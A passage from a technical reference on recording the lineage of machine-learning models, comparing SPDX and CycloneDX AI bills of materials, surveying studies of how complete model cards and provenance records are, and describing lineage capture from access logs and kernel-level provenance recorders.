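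CISA and its partners also dropped a 2021 provision that asked recipients to tolerate mistakes, on the grounds that better tools now let recipients expect accurate data. That may be fair for software libraries, where a tool can read the list of packages a program installs, but training data seldom has such a list.

### M2 in SPDX

The minimum elements don't prescribe a file format. CISA and its partners identify two in wide use, SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is a Linux Foundation project. Version 3 added profiles, which are sets of extra fields for particular subjects, including one for AI and one for datasets. An SPDX document consists of elements joined by typed relationships, so it can hold the same kind of graph as ML Metadata.

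The shortened entry for M2 below follows the SPDX 3.0.1 specification (2024). It leaves out licences, details of who created the entry, most of D2's fields and the full web addresses that serve as identifiers.

```
{ "type": "ai_AIPackage", "spdxId": "M2", "name": "M2",
  "software_packageVersion": "2",
  "software_primaryPurpose": "model",
  "software_downloadLocation": "models/M2",
  "suppliedBy": "the-company",
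  "releaseTime": "2026-09-01T00:00:00Z",
  "ai_hyperparameter": [ { "key": "learning_rate", "value": "0.00005" },
                         { "key": "steps", "value": "8000" } ],
  "verifiedUsing": [ { "algorithm": "sha256", "hashValue": "5e1f..." } ] }

{ "type": "software_File", "spdxId": "M1", "name": "M1",
  "verifiedUsing": [ { "algorithm": "sha256", "hashValue": "a3c0..." } ] }

{ "type": "dataset_DatasetPackage", "spdxId": "D2", "name": "D2",
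  "dataset_datasetType": [ "structured" ],
  "verifiedUsing": [ { "algorithm": "sha256", "hashValue": "91be..." } ] }

{ "type": "Relationship", "from": "M2", "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
  "to": [ "M1" ], "completeness": "incomplete" }

{ "type": "Relationship", "from": "M2", "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
  "to": [ "D2" ], "completeness": "noAssertion" }
```

The relationships can be read as "M2 is a descendant of M1" and "M2 has been trained on D2." The completeness value is the author's claim about the list. "Complete" means the author knows the list is exhaustive, "incomplete" means the author knows it isn't, and "noAssertion" means the author makes no claim. The company marks the list of ancestors as "incomplete" because M2 also descends from B. It uses "noAssertion" for the training data because it can't rule out that job 2 read something else.

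The specification doesn't limit the `descendantOf` relationship to direct parents, which is a drawback for tracing lineage. An entry could correctly list only B as M2's ancestor, and a reader who took B for the direct parent would never look for M1 or D1. The Build profile avoids this problem because it can represent job 2 as its own element, with M1, D2 and C as inputs and M2 as the output.

SPDX has two special values for an empty list. `NoneElement` means there is nothing to list, so the company could use it to claim that M2 has no ancestors. `NoAssertionElement` means that the author tried to find out and failed, never tried, or is deliberately giving no information. It therefore doesn't distinguish unknown information from withheld information, which CISA and its partners want authors to separate. An author can record the difference in the free-text comment field.

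Few of the fields that matter for lineage are mandatory in the SPDX AI profile. A model entry needs a name, version, supplier, purpose, release time and download location, but no hash, settings or training information. According to the profile's definition page, SPDX's *AI*, a document conforms if each model also has two licence relationships, one for the licence its supplier declared and one for the licence the document's author concluded applies. A bill that lists no parent model or training data can therefore conform.

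The mandatory fields are suited to published products. M1 has no release time because it never left the company, so the entry above describes it as a plain file. A dataset entry also requires a release time, as well as a download location. The company never published D2, so it would have to decide which date and internal address to give.

The SPDX format is still changing. The first release candidate of version 3.1 has 76 relationship types, up from 59, and updates both the AI and dataset profiles (Bennet, 2026, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*). The SPDX project released it for testing and warns that features may change before the final version.

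### M2 in CycloneDX

CycloneDX began in 2017 with OWASP, a non-profit community for software security. It is also an official standard, and Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) is the second edition. An equivalent shortened entry for M2 looks like this:

```
"components": [
  { "type": "machine-learning-model", "bom-ref": "M2",
    "name": "M2", "version": "2",
    "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5e1f..." } ],
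    "pedigree": { "ancestors": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "M1", "version": "1",
        "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "a3c0..." } ] } ] },
    "modelCard": { "modelParameters": {
      "approach": { "type": "supervised" },
      "datasets": [ { "ref": "D2" } ] } } },
  { "type": "data", "bom-ref": "D2", "name": "D2",
    "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "91be..." } ] }
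]
```

CycloneDX records a model's parent under `pedigree`, a structure for any component that somebody has modified, combined or redistributed. The dataset goes under `modelCard`, which only components of the type `machine-learning-model` may have. A model card describes a model's intended uses, limitations, training data and performance. HexDocs' *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, which reproduces the version 1.7 definition, traces this part of the format to TensorFlow's Model Card Toolkit.

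CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives an official example in which a text-to-speech model has an earlier phoneme model as its ancestor. The entry gives the ancestor's name and version and links to two other documents, one containing its model card and one describing how it was produced. Readers can trace the chain without one enormous file if the links still work and they have permission to open them. The entry doesn't include a hash for the ancestor, so a reader who downloaded the earlier model couldn't use the entry to confirm that it was the right one. Adding a hash, as for M1 above, takes one line.

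Finding a model's descendants is harder in either format. SPDX has an `ancestorOf` relationship, which the makers of B could use to list the models that descend from it. But they would have to learn of M2 first, and the company has no duty to tell them. Someone who wants every descendant of B has to collect many bills and search them all for B.

### How authors fill in the fields

An author can write a bill by hand, and this may be the only way to record where a dataset came from or why researchers chose a parent. The author has to find the facts, often by asking the researchers. If nobody remembers whether M2 started from M1 or B, the bill will contain a guess. Handwritten bills also go out of date. Both CISA's group and the G7 group expect the author to update the bill when details change, but a company that retrains `invoice-reader` every month could easily copy last month's document and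 miss a changed dataset.

**From a model card.** A program can generate a bill from a published model card by moving the card's contents into the matching fields. If the card follows the structure that CycloneDX took from TensorFlow's toolkit, the fields map almost one to one. If the card is prose, the program has to pick out names from sentences such as "we fine-tuned B on a collection of invoices". The program needs no help from the developer, which is useful to a buyer with hundreds of models in service. However, the bill cannot contain more than the card does. If the card omits M1, so does the bill, and a dataset's name in the card becomes a dataset component with no hash. A well-formed file can also make a vague claim look firmer than it did in the card.

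**From the finished files.** Pitloom, a tool announced in SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026), writes SPDX 3 documents for Python applications and AI models. For applications, it takes metadata from six common Python packaging systems. For models, it reads the files themselves, in formats that include PyTorch, ONNX and Safetensors. This method accurately records properties of the files, such as a hash or the shape of the weights. But a weights file identifies the parent model or the training data only if someone added that information to its metadata. A generator of this kind could therefore describe M2 well but omit M1 and D2.

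**From the training job.** A program can also assemble the bill from what the job's software recorded during the run. In a pipeline that uses ML Metadata, the program would turn each artifact into a file, model or dataset entry, each execution into an SPDX build, and each event into an input or output relationship. M1 and D2 would appear in the bill without anyone typing their names. A program that reads an MLflow run could do the same with the logged dataset and the parent tag.

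The bill then has the same strengths and faults as the record it comes from. If the researcher's tag gives B as M2's parent, the bill will too. The program also has to interpret the record, because an input event shows only that a dataset went into a job, not how the job used it. If the program labels every input `trainedOn`, a set of invoices that job 2 used only for testing will appear as training data. MLflow can record the difference, because its logging call lets the script state each dataset's purpose. The company can support the bill with signed provenance for job 2, which contains the same hashes.

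| Source of the bill | Best at | Errors it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Reasons, origins, licences | Wrong memories, old text copied into new bills |
| Model card | Models from other organisations | Omissions and vague names in the card, misread prose |
| Finished files | Hashes, formats, architecture | Parent and data missing unless the metadata contains them |
| Training job | Parent, datasets, settings | Missing or false log entries, unlogged inputs, test data labelled as training data |

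A careful company would combine these sources, taking hashes from the files, inputs from the job and licences from a person. The element for generation context can hold only part of this history because it describes the bill as a whole, so a reader has to ask the bill's author whether a program observed the parent model or a person typed it in. Researchers have published some figures on how often generators and model cards leave such fields empty.

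### What buyers use a bill for

The main purpose of a bill of materials is to find vulnerabilities. When somebody reports a flaw in a library, an organisation with SBOMs can search them for the library's name and version, and CISA's group expects this to shorten the response considerably. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, gives the same reason for the AI version in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). If researchers found a backdoor in B, each customer would search for B in the bills of the products it uses. The search would find M2 only if M2's bill, or a linked bill for M1, lists B, which is two generations back. A match would not show whether the product is affected, because fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor or left it intact. Producers can state in a separate security advisory whether a known flaw affects a given product.

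The G7 group warns that a bill alone is not enough to protect a supply chain, and that organisations must connect it to scanning tools and advisories. Those connections are less developed for models. A flaw in a library usually gets a public identifier that software can match against a bill, but a poisoned dataset may have only a name that several organisations use for different versions.

Buyers can also use a bill to check that every component's licence permits their plans, and CISA's group made the licence a required field in 2026. But a bill for M2 that listed only D2 would pass this check even if M2 had inherited a ban on commercial use from D1.

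A buyer can ask for a bill of materials before signing a contract. CISA and its partners advise organisations to request one and to specify in the contract what it must contain and how often the supplier must update it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. A contract may make the voluntary G7 elements binding on an AI supplier.

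All three uses involve a recipient who has the product and needs to know what went into it, which is why bills normally describe released systems. The general elements call for a new SBOM for each build or release a producer issues, and SPDX's mandatory release time and download location make little sense for a checkpoint that one researcher tried briefly. Most of the models in Google's production pipelines, for example, never reached a recipient.

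The formats allow a company to generate a bill for every internal job, and with a generator in the training software this would take little effort. The resulting records would be much like those in a tracker or metadata store, though in a different file format, and would depend just as much on where researchers start their jobs. Without such a policy, M3 has no bill, and no rule requires one because nobody outside the company has received the model. If a colleague later fine-tuned M3 and the company sold the result, the bill for that product would be the first document that should list M3 as an ancestor. Its author would have to learn of M3 from the colleague or from whoever ran job 3.

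## How complete these records are where they have been measured

Most measurements of lineage records come from places that outsiders can inspect. Researchers can download the public documentation of every model on Hugging Face and count what it contains, and they can count signatures and provenance statements on package registries such as npm and PyPI. They cannot inspect the tracker of a company that trains its models in private.

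This makes coverage the hardest property to measure, because a public hub shows only uploaded models, not every job that was run. If the company in the running example published only M2, with a careful model card, a survey of the hub would count one documented model out of one and miss M1 and M3. Published models may also be a small share of all models, since most of the models in Google's production pipelines never reached deployment.

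### Coverage: model cards, signatures and trackers

A model card is the most basic record a published model can have. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected metadata for 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found cards for 67.04% of them. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) similarly reports that over 31% of models had no card in March 2025.

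*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of models without a card at over 60% in one place and over 50% in another. These figures probably include models whose cards give no useful information about their origin. One of the works it cites, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), examined more than 800,000 models and found that about 36% had no card. It then used Llama 3, a language model, to classify the remaining cards, and about 35% of those had no useful information about the model's origin. Together the two groups make up about 60% of the models. An older count, in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), did find that 60.38% of 55,280 models had no card at all. For 2025, about a third without a card is the better-supported estimate.

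Laufer and colleagues found the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically" in the model cards of about 30% of derivative models, and suspected that fine-tuning libraries had generated these cards. On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as its child's.

Signed records are much rarer. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, checked the latest release of packages in four registries: crates.io (Rust), npm (JavaScript), PyPI (Python) and RubyGems (Ruby). Depending on the registry, between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages had provenance. These percentages are not weighted by downloads, so an abandoned package counts as much as a popular one.

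Earlier figures are lower still, but they measure different things. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that about 4% of PyPI projects listed a signature in 2016. In 2023, 0.1% of npm packages and 0.5% of PyPI packages published signed releases in their GitHub repositories. Another count that year found a comparably low signing rate on Hugging Face. That count predates the OpenSSF's model-signing format, so it doesn't measure adoption of that format.

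Projects that adopt provenance evidently had more orderly release processes to begin with. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from source and compared the results with the published files. When they ignored provenance and guessed the source commit from clues such as version tags, the share they could verify was already 16.5 to 39.9 percentage points higher for packages with provenance than for those without. Using the commit recorded in the provenance added at most 3.6 points, and on RubyGems it lowered the share by 0.9 points. If the first AI developers to sign their training records are also more orderly than the rest, a study of them would give too favourable a picture of the others.

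Evidence about experiment trackers is more limited. *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of practitioners, reports high adoption of experiment monitoring and of sharing experiment outcomes. The answers are self-reported, and people can monitor experiments in a spreadsheet instead of a tracker.

*MLXP* (2024) gives reasons why some practitioners don't use trackers. It cites earlier work that concluded these tools are less mature than those for ordinary software engineering. Popular trackers such as MLflow typically don't help users launch many jobs through a cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. Trackers that do, such as Weights & Biases, often require users to learn a separate submission tool. *MLXP* presents a competing tracker, which is a reason to stress these shortcomings, but the scheduler problem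 could leave gaps in the records, because a busy researcher can easily launch a job without recording it when the two are separate tasks.

Even a precise survey of how many researchers use a tracker would not measure coverage, the share of jobs registered. If one researcher ran all three jobs in the example and registered two, adoption would be 100% and coverage two thirds.

None of these studies counts the internal jobs of a frontier AI developer. OpenAI's purchase of Neptune showed that its researchers use a tracker, but calculating coverage would also require the number of jobs that ran on its clusters.

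### Field completeness: parents and datasets on Hugging Face

According to Horwitz and colleagues, fewer than 30% of Hugging Face models specify their parent, and fewer than 15% report accuracy. The first figure counts all models, including those trained from scratch, which have no parent to name. The share of fine-tuned models that name their parent must therefore be higher, but calculating it would require knowing which models are fine-tuned.

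*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) avoids this problem by looking only at derived models. It examines a benchmark in which software has to find the base model of each of 2,055 models, 94% of them fine-tunes. The benchmark's makers had removed the structured block at the top of each model card, which may contain a field for the base model. A simple program searched the remaining text for model names and found the right one for 54.3% of the models, nearly always the first model the card mentioned. This figure describes only the text, because the other cards might have named the base model in the removed block.

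Records of training data are missing more often. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a licence audit, found that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data in their metadata. The text of the card may also describe it. In a sample of 378 cards from 2023, 57.7% had a section on training data, though such a section may contain little detail. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), whose researchers read the cards of 500 models, found that about 80% gave no insight into the training process.

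Completeness also varies by the kind of information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation and computing needs, while several other categories fell below 50%. Authors may more readily document what they need to run and promote a model than what an auditor would want. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), four trained annotators looked up by hand information that was missing from the metadata and cards, including whether a model derived from another.

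### Field completeness: bills of materials

For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated CycloneDX AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models. They used OWASP's generator, which reads a model's metadata, card and configuration. They chose models with more than 100 downloads, which are about 3% of the 2.9 million on the hub.

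The generator scores each bill out of 100. The average was 54.31, and every bill scored between 46.60 and 68.70. But 20 of the points, before deductions for missing fields, are for basic CycloneDX file structure, which every bill had. The more informative fields varied widely.

| Field in the generated bill | Share of bills that have it |
|---|---|
| Description | 99.99% |
| Description with more than placeholder text | 0.22% |
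| Licence | 73.14% |
| Dataset | 39.35% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The first two rows show how misleading a count of filled fields can be. Nearly every bill had a description, but only 211 had a meaningful one. In the last row, the generator probably failed to extract information on intended use. More than half of the cards in the 2023 sample had a section on it, so it is unlikely that none of 97,940 popular models did. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction logic may affect which fields appear. The percentages therefore combine omissions by card authors with omissions by the generator.

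The fields that Erfan and colleagues counted do not include a parent model. A bill for M2 could reach the highest score they observed without mentioning M1, so these scores do not measure how well bills record ancestry.

Their figures for datasets and licences are also far above those for the whole hub. Datasets appear in 39.35% of the bills, compared with 7.1% of all models. Licences appear in 73.14%, while Horwitz and colleagues found licence details for only 8% of models. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* cites another count, in which nearly a third of cards included licensing information. Popularity explains part of the difference, since people who publish a widely used model have more reason to document it. The counts also differ in what they accept as licence information. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing which models they cover.

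Models with one kind of provenance information tend to have other kinds too. Among models whose bills of materials linked to a research paper, 64.93% also listed a dataset, compared with 35.35% of the others. A buyer who checks only well-documented models would therefore get a poor idea of how complete the other records are.

For ordinary software, researchers can test generators more strictly by running several on the same project. *Mind the Gap* (2026) did this with three widely used tools, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on JavaScript and Rust projects. It compared their output with each project's lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency, including indirect ones. The tools disagreed substantially about which dependencies a project had. Without a lock file, they disagreed more or produced empty bills. None of the tools ever filled in the mandatory supplier field.

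Part of the problem lies in the projects, which don't always specify the versions of their dependencies. While building a test set for *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), researchers found no explicit version for 74.4% of the dependencies they detected. The standards also leave some choices to the tools. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) notes that some tools scan every folder in a project and so list components that only the release process uses.

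*Software Dark Matter* (2026) collects older comparisons. In one, nine tools reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application. These counts overstate the disagreement about the application's contents, because they depend on which vulnerability lists each tool uses as well as which components it finds. In another comparison, 51% of more than 3,500 images from Docker Hub, a library of packaged software environments, contained manually installed software, and prominent generators missed 30–70% of those installations.

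These results are probably the best case for AI bills of materials, because training data rarely has an equivalent of a lock file. Generators of software bills of materials can read lock files and package databases, and they fail most often where someone bypassed the usual tools.

Signed provenance can be incomplete too. Solarin and colleagues examined 134 packages that had provenance but whose rebuilt copies did not match the published files byte for byte. They identified 185 causes, and the most common, accounting for 47 of them, was that the rebuild used a different version of a build tool or dependency. The project's files often did not record the original versions, so an independent party could not tell which ones to install. In one package, a compiler had changed from version 3.2.3 to 3.2.6 and generated different code. Similarly, if a provenance statement for job 2 omitted the version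 of the training framework, a reader could not tell which version to install, though an exact match would be unlikely for a model even with the right version.

### Accuracy: licences

Researchers have studied the accuracy of licence records more than that of any other field, partly because they can often trace a dataset back to the terms its creators chose. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 44 collections containing 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning. With guidance from legal and AI experts, it traced each dataset from its original source to the packaged collection. *Unsettled Law* (2024) summarises the audit's findings for popular hosting sites, where about 70% of the datasets either had no stated licence or had a label more permissive than their creators intended. This figure combines missing licences with overly permissive labels, which are harder to catch because they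 give a careful developer no reason to check.

In a later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether datasets and models include the documents their licence labels require. They started from the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and traced links from datasets to models and from models to applications on GitHub. They kept only models that applications used and that had at least one "like" or were ancestors of a model that did. From these supply chains, they examined 1,015 datasets and 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences, such as MIT. These licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text, but 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked it.

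A licence label can be correct even when the licence text is missing, since the author may well have meant to grant those rights, but the next user then lacks the document that the grant depends on. Both the licence text and a copyright notice were included in 74.2% of applications on GitHub, compared with 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models. This suggests that much of the gap is due to software developers' habits rather than the difficulty of the task.

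Laufer and colleagues found that 14.98% of child models had a different licence from their parent, among 320,065 pairs in which both models stated one. Changes usually went from restrictive to permissive terms. For example, when the child of a model under Google's Gemma licence had a different licence, it was most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, although the Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include its terms.

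The 14.98% is not an error rate, because some licences let a developer choose new terms for a derivative, so a change can be legitimate, and a child that copies a wrong label from its parent counts as unchanged. Such audits also cover only models that declare their origins. *Don't Trust the Label* could trace licences from datasets to models only for the 7.1% of models that state their training data, and it relied on labels that authors supplied themselves.

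### Accuracy: parents, datasets and source commits

No study reports how often the parent stated for a model on Hugging Face is false. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that the base-model field is optional and that nobody verifies it, so they could not use it as the correct answer when testing their tool for detecting parentage. Instead they assembled 15 models whose parents the developers had documented elsewhere, such as in technical reports. Fifteen models are enough to test a tool on easy cases but far too few to estimate an error rate for the hub.

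Known errors came to light through individual disputes. Bin Adil and Aamir describe Llama3-V, which turned out in 2024 to be substantially copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In this case and two others, people with the right skills happened to investigate. Nobody can infer from these cases how many false statements went unnoticed.

A milder error seems to be common. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* found that informative cards often named only the original base model and not the direct parent. Its researchers read 500 randomly chosen cards by hand and estimated that, of the roughly 330,000 models with informative cards, fewer than half had cards that named the direct parent. That is at most about a fifth of all the models in the study. The estimate is rough because the researchers had no independent list of true parents. In the running example, such a card would describe M2 as a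 fine-tune of B and leave out M1.

Automatic capture does not always produce a usable record. When a developer saves a model, software may write the name or location of the starting checkpoint into a configuration file. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats these entries only as candidates, because they often refer to something in the developer's own environment, such as a local folder, that matches no public model. Such a location may have been accurate when the job ran, but it does not help anyone else identify the checkpoint, as a hash would. Where models stated a parent in both the configuration file and the card, the two agreed, but this is weak evidence that they are right because both may have the same origin.

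Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset references from model cards and matched 10,193 of them (81%) to a dataset on the hub. Some of the rest left out the name of the organisation that published the dataset, and others may have referred to data that was private, renamed or deleted.

Signed provenance can contain false values without dishonesty or forgery. Eleven of the 185 causes in the study by Solarin and colleagues were mismatches over the source commit. These often arose when an automated release process started from one commit, changed the version number, saved the change as a second commit and published the package from that second commit. The provenance recorded the first. A training job that modifies its own configuration after starting could produce the same discrepancy.

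Those 11 cases do not give an error rate for provenance, because Solarin and colleagues examined only packages that had failed an exact match. They also relied on an AI coding agent for most of the analysis. The agent had to test each proposed cause by correcting it and checking whether the match improved, and a second agent reviewed the classification.

### The measurements by property

The table lists the main measurements. Dates refer to the data where the study gives them and otherwise to publication.

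| Property | Study | Sample and method | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* | Count of cards for 55,280 Hugging Face models | 2023 | 60.38% had no card |
| Coverage | *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* | Over 800,000 Hugging Face models; a language model read the cards | 2024 | About 36% had no card; about 60% had none or an uninformative one |
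| Coverage | Laufer and colleagues | Metadata and cards of 1.86 million Hugging Face models | 2025 | 67.04% had a card |
| Coverage | Solarin and colleagues | Latest releases in four software registries | 2026 | 2.0–6.6% had provenance |
| Field completeness | Horwitz and colleagues | Documentation of over 1.5 million Hugging Face models | 2025 | Fewer than 30% named a parent |
| Field completeness | *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* | Text of the cards of 2,055 derived models | 2026 | 54.3% named the right base model |
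| Field completeness | *Don't Trust the Label* | Hugging Face metadata | 2026 | 7.1% declared training data |
| Field completeness | Erfan and colleagues | Generated bills for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads | 2026 | 39.35% listed a dataset, 73.14% a licence |
| Field completeness | Jewitt and colleagues | Files of 1,015 datasets and 4,077 models with permissive labels | August 2025 | 3.5% of datasets and 4.2% of models included the licence text |
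| Field completeness | *Software Dark Matter*, citing earlier work | Generators on over 3,500 software images | Before 2026 | Tools missed 30–70% of manual installations |
| Field completeness and accuracy | *The Data Provenance Initiative*, as summarised in *Unsettled Law* | Expert-guided audit of 1,858 datasets | 2023 | About 70% had no licence or too permissive a label |
| Accuracy | *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* | 500 cards read by hand | 2024 | Fewer than half of informative cards named the direct parent |
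| Accuracy | Laufer and colleagues | 320,065 pairs of parent and child | 2025 | 14.98% had different licences, some legitimately |
| Accuracy | Jewitt and colleagues | 12,514 dataset references in model cards | August 2025 | 81% matched a dataset on the hub |
| Accuracy | Solarin and colleagues | 134 packages with provenance that failed an exact rebuild | 2026 | 11 of 185 causes were mismatched source commits |

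## Capturing lineage without asking the user: access logs, sandboxes and admission checks

Many of the empty fields on Hugging Face depended on people to fill them in. Inside a company, the platform can record more of this information automatically, because every job reads its inputs and writes its outputs through software and machines that the company controls. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to get lineage from those reads and writes: logging them in shared libraries, extracting them from infrastructure logs, and confining each job to a list of declared inputs.

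Access logs, sandboxes and admission checks all require every dataset and model to have a unique identifier and versions that nobody can change. Google found this kind of capture difficult to add to existing training workflows.

To compare the methods, suppose job 2 did more than its provenance statement lists. It read M1, D2, a word list W for correcting supplier names, and a set of test invoices T. It saved four checkpoints, and the last became M2.

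### Logging in the libraries that read data and write checkpoints

Training programs usually call one library to load data and another to load and save checkpoints. A company can change these libraries so that each call also writes a lineage event. When job 2 loads D2, the data library records the job's identifier and the dataset's version. The checkpoint library does the same when the job reads M1 and writes M2. The researcher adds nothing to the script, whereas MLflow's automatic logging requires a line of code to turn it on.

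Google's internal catalogue gives every dataset version and model version a globally unique identifier, which many of Google's loading libraries accept. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that this lets Google link a job to the exact version it loaded. Each catalogue entry also has an owner, a location and a SHA-256 hash.

Companies that use many tools need a common format for such events. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes OpenLineage, an open standard that specifies the message a tool sends when an execution starts, finishes or fails. The message lists the datasets the execution read and wrote. In OpenLineage, a "Run" is the execution itself, whereas in this reference a run is a tracker's entry about a job.

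Library events are easy to interpret, because a loading call can label D2 as training data and T as test data. But they don't cover every way a program can read a file. If `finetune.py` opened W with an ordinary Python command, the libraries would write no event. Job 3, which nobody registered, would leave events if it used the company's libraries, but not if it used an unmodified public framework. Recording events takes little computing time, and most of the effort goes into building an integration for each new framework or file format.

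### Extracting lineage from access logs

A storage system can log every file access regardless of which library made it. A simplified log for job 2 might look like this:

```
time    job     action   path
09:02   job-2   read     /models/M1/part-1
09:04   job-2   read     /datasets/D2/part-1
09:04   job-2   read     /shared/words.txt
11:40   job-2   write    /scratch/job-2/step-2000
11:41   job-2   read     /datasets/T/part-1
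18:15   job-2   write    /scratch/job-2/step-8000
```

A program could convert the log into lineage as follows.

1. Group the entries by job.
2. Use the catalogue to translate paths into artifacts, so that hundreds of file parts become one dataset, D2.
3. Discard temporary files and software libraries.
4. Link each checkpoint to everything the job read before writing it.

The result for M2 includes W, which the libraries missed, and T, because the job read T before it wrote the final checkpoint. The log can't show whether the job trained on T or only tested the model with it. Chaudhuri and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty, because the logs can cover all file accesses but are hard to relate accurately to models and datasets.

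Grouping entries by job can also be difficult because some logs identify only the account that read a file, and Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* notes that several jobs may share one identity. If a shared service reads D2 once and passes the data to five jobs, the storage log will list only the service.

For job 3, the log would show reads of B and writes of M3 even if nobody registered the job, provided the job used storage that keeps logs. The company could therefore count jobs without relying on researchers and compare that count with its tracker. In April 2024, Google was exploring ways to extract provenance from its existing data-access logs, so that it would not have to rely on its AI platforms for the whole list of inputs. The logging infrastructure already existed, so most of the new work would be processing and interpreting the logs.

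### Goods: Google's dataset catalogue

Google had already tried to reconstruct lineage from logs on a very large scale. *Goods* (Halevy, Korn and colleagues, 2016) describes a catalogue of the company's datasets. Goods let teams use their own tools and collected information afterwards by searching storage systems and logs, whereas many data-management systems require teams to publish their datasets through a central tool.

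The catalogue covered six storage systems and more than 20 file formats. It held 26 billion datasets, counting only those that every Google engineer could read. Halevy and colleagues expected the number to more than double once they added restricted datasets and more storage systems. Spending one second on each dataset would have taken 1,000 machines about 300 days. Each day, 1.6 billion file paths appeared and the same number disappeared.

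Goods inferred lineage from logs of production jobs. If a job read D1 and wrote D2, the catalogue listed D2 as downstream of D1. Repeating this step gave longer chains. Computing the full graph would have taken too much processing, so Halevy and colleagues used only a sample of the access events and followed each chain for only a few steps.

Sampling is more likely to miss inputs that a job reads only a few times. Suppose a system keeps a random 1% of events and job 2 reads D2 as 500 separate files. The chance that the log keeps at least one of those reads is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If the job reads W once, the chance is only 1%. A sampled log would probably show the main dataset but miss a small file that the job read once. Tracing lineage back only a few steps would miss the early ancestors of a checkpoint that researchers had fine-tuned many times.

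Goods also grouped datasets whose paths differed only in details such as the date or version number, and displayed lineage for the whole group. An engineer can use this to find out which teams depend on a dataset, but would need lineage for individual versions to find out whether M2 learned from the version of D2 with faulty labels.

Goods also had to record files before they were deleted. Many files in a pipeline exist for only a few days, but they connect the datasets that remain, and Halevy and colleagues warned that nobody could recover these links if the catalogue lost them. Checkpoints can also be temporary. If the company deletes M1 after producing M2, a later search of its storage will not find M1, so the link between them has to come from logs made while M1 existed.

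There could also be many false links. Goods's own jobs read almost every dataset in the company, so they potentially had billions of datasets upstream. Goods still relied on people for some information. Dataset owners could add descriptions, which helped the catalogue's makers filter out experimental datasets.

### Recording in the operating system

Storage logs cover only the systems that produce them, so they can miss local files a program reads and data it receives from another program. Ordinary programs do both through the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a recorder there can observe them without help from the application. PASS, an early system of this kind, did not protect its records against deliberate falsification.

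Bates, Tian and colleagues (2015), in *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, designed Linux Provenance Modules (LPM) for machines that an attacker may have entered. They required complete mediation, meaning that every relevant event must pass through the recorder. Linux already had a framework that checks permission before each security-sensitive operation, and other researchers had verified the placement of those checks. LPM added more than 170 recording points, one directly after each check.

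When job 2 opens D2 under LPM, the kernel first checks whether the job has permission. If it does, LPM tries to record the access, and the kernel opens the file only if LPM succeeds. LPM does not record attempts that the permission check refuses.

This rule keeps the record complete but makes the machine less reliable. If an attacker exhausts the resources the recorder needs, the kernel refuses further operations and the machine stops working. That would be a serious drawback in a large training job, where one failed machine can interrupt many others.

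LPM also depends on the kernel being genuine. Bates and colleagues used secure boot to prevent a machine from starting with an altered kernel, and remote attestation to let others check which kernel it had started. Security rules inside the machine protected the recorder from ordinary programs.

They measured the overhead on three workloads and compared it with published figures for PASS.

| Workload | LPM | PASS |
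|---|---|---|
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 2.7% | 15.6% |
| Simulated email server | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| Searching biological sequences | 4.8% | 0.7%, on a different workload |

The last LPM figure is slightly uncertain, because the published times of 376 and 390 seconds imply 3.7%. Individual file operations slowed down much more. For example, opening and closing a file took 42% longer. Training jobs that mostly do calculations might slow down very little, but a job that reads millions of small files could be noticeably slower.

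The records also take up a lot of space. Compiling the kernel took about ten minutes and produced 3.7 gigabytes of raw records, which compressed to 450 megabytes. At that rate, one machine would generate about 520 gigabytes a day before compression, though most training involves far fewer file operations than compiling.

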